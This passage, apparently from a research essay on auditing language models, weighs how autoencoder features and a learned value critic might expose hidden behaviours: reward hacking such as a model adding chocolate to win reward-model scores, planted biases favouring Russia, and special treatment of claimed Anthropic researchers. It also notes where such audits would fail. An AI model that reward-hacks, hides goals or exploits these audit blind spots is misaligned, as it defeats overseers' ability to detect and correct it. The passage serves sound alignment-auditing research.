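The module would be more useful for deciding which leads to follow. If an autoencoder produced 200 suspicious features and only ten were active when the value score rose, the auditor could begin with those ten. This might have helped the AuditBench agent ignore some false confessions. It would have been less help to the agent that saw features for programming contests but asked the wrong questions, because that agent already had a good lead. The module would probably have missed the special treatment of Anthropic's researchers unless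 someone in the conversation claimed to be one.

A critic's usefulness would also depend on how the model had acquired its aim, because a critic learns from rewards. A critic trained alongside the 2025 model during reinforcement learning would have learned which replies earned high scores, so it might have exposed many of the reward model's flaws. But it would make the same forecasts whether the model added chocolate out of habit or because it wanted the score.

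The AuditBench models present a different difficulty. They learned their behaviours by imitating text, without any reward, so a critic would have had nothing to learn from. It might have given an ordinary score to a reply that favoured Russia, even though the model kept writing such replies.
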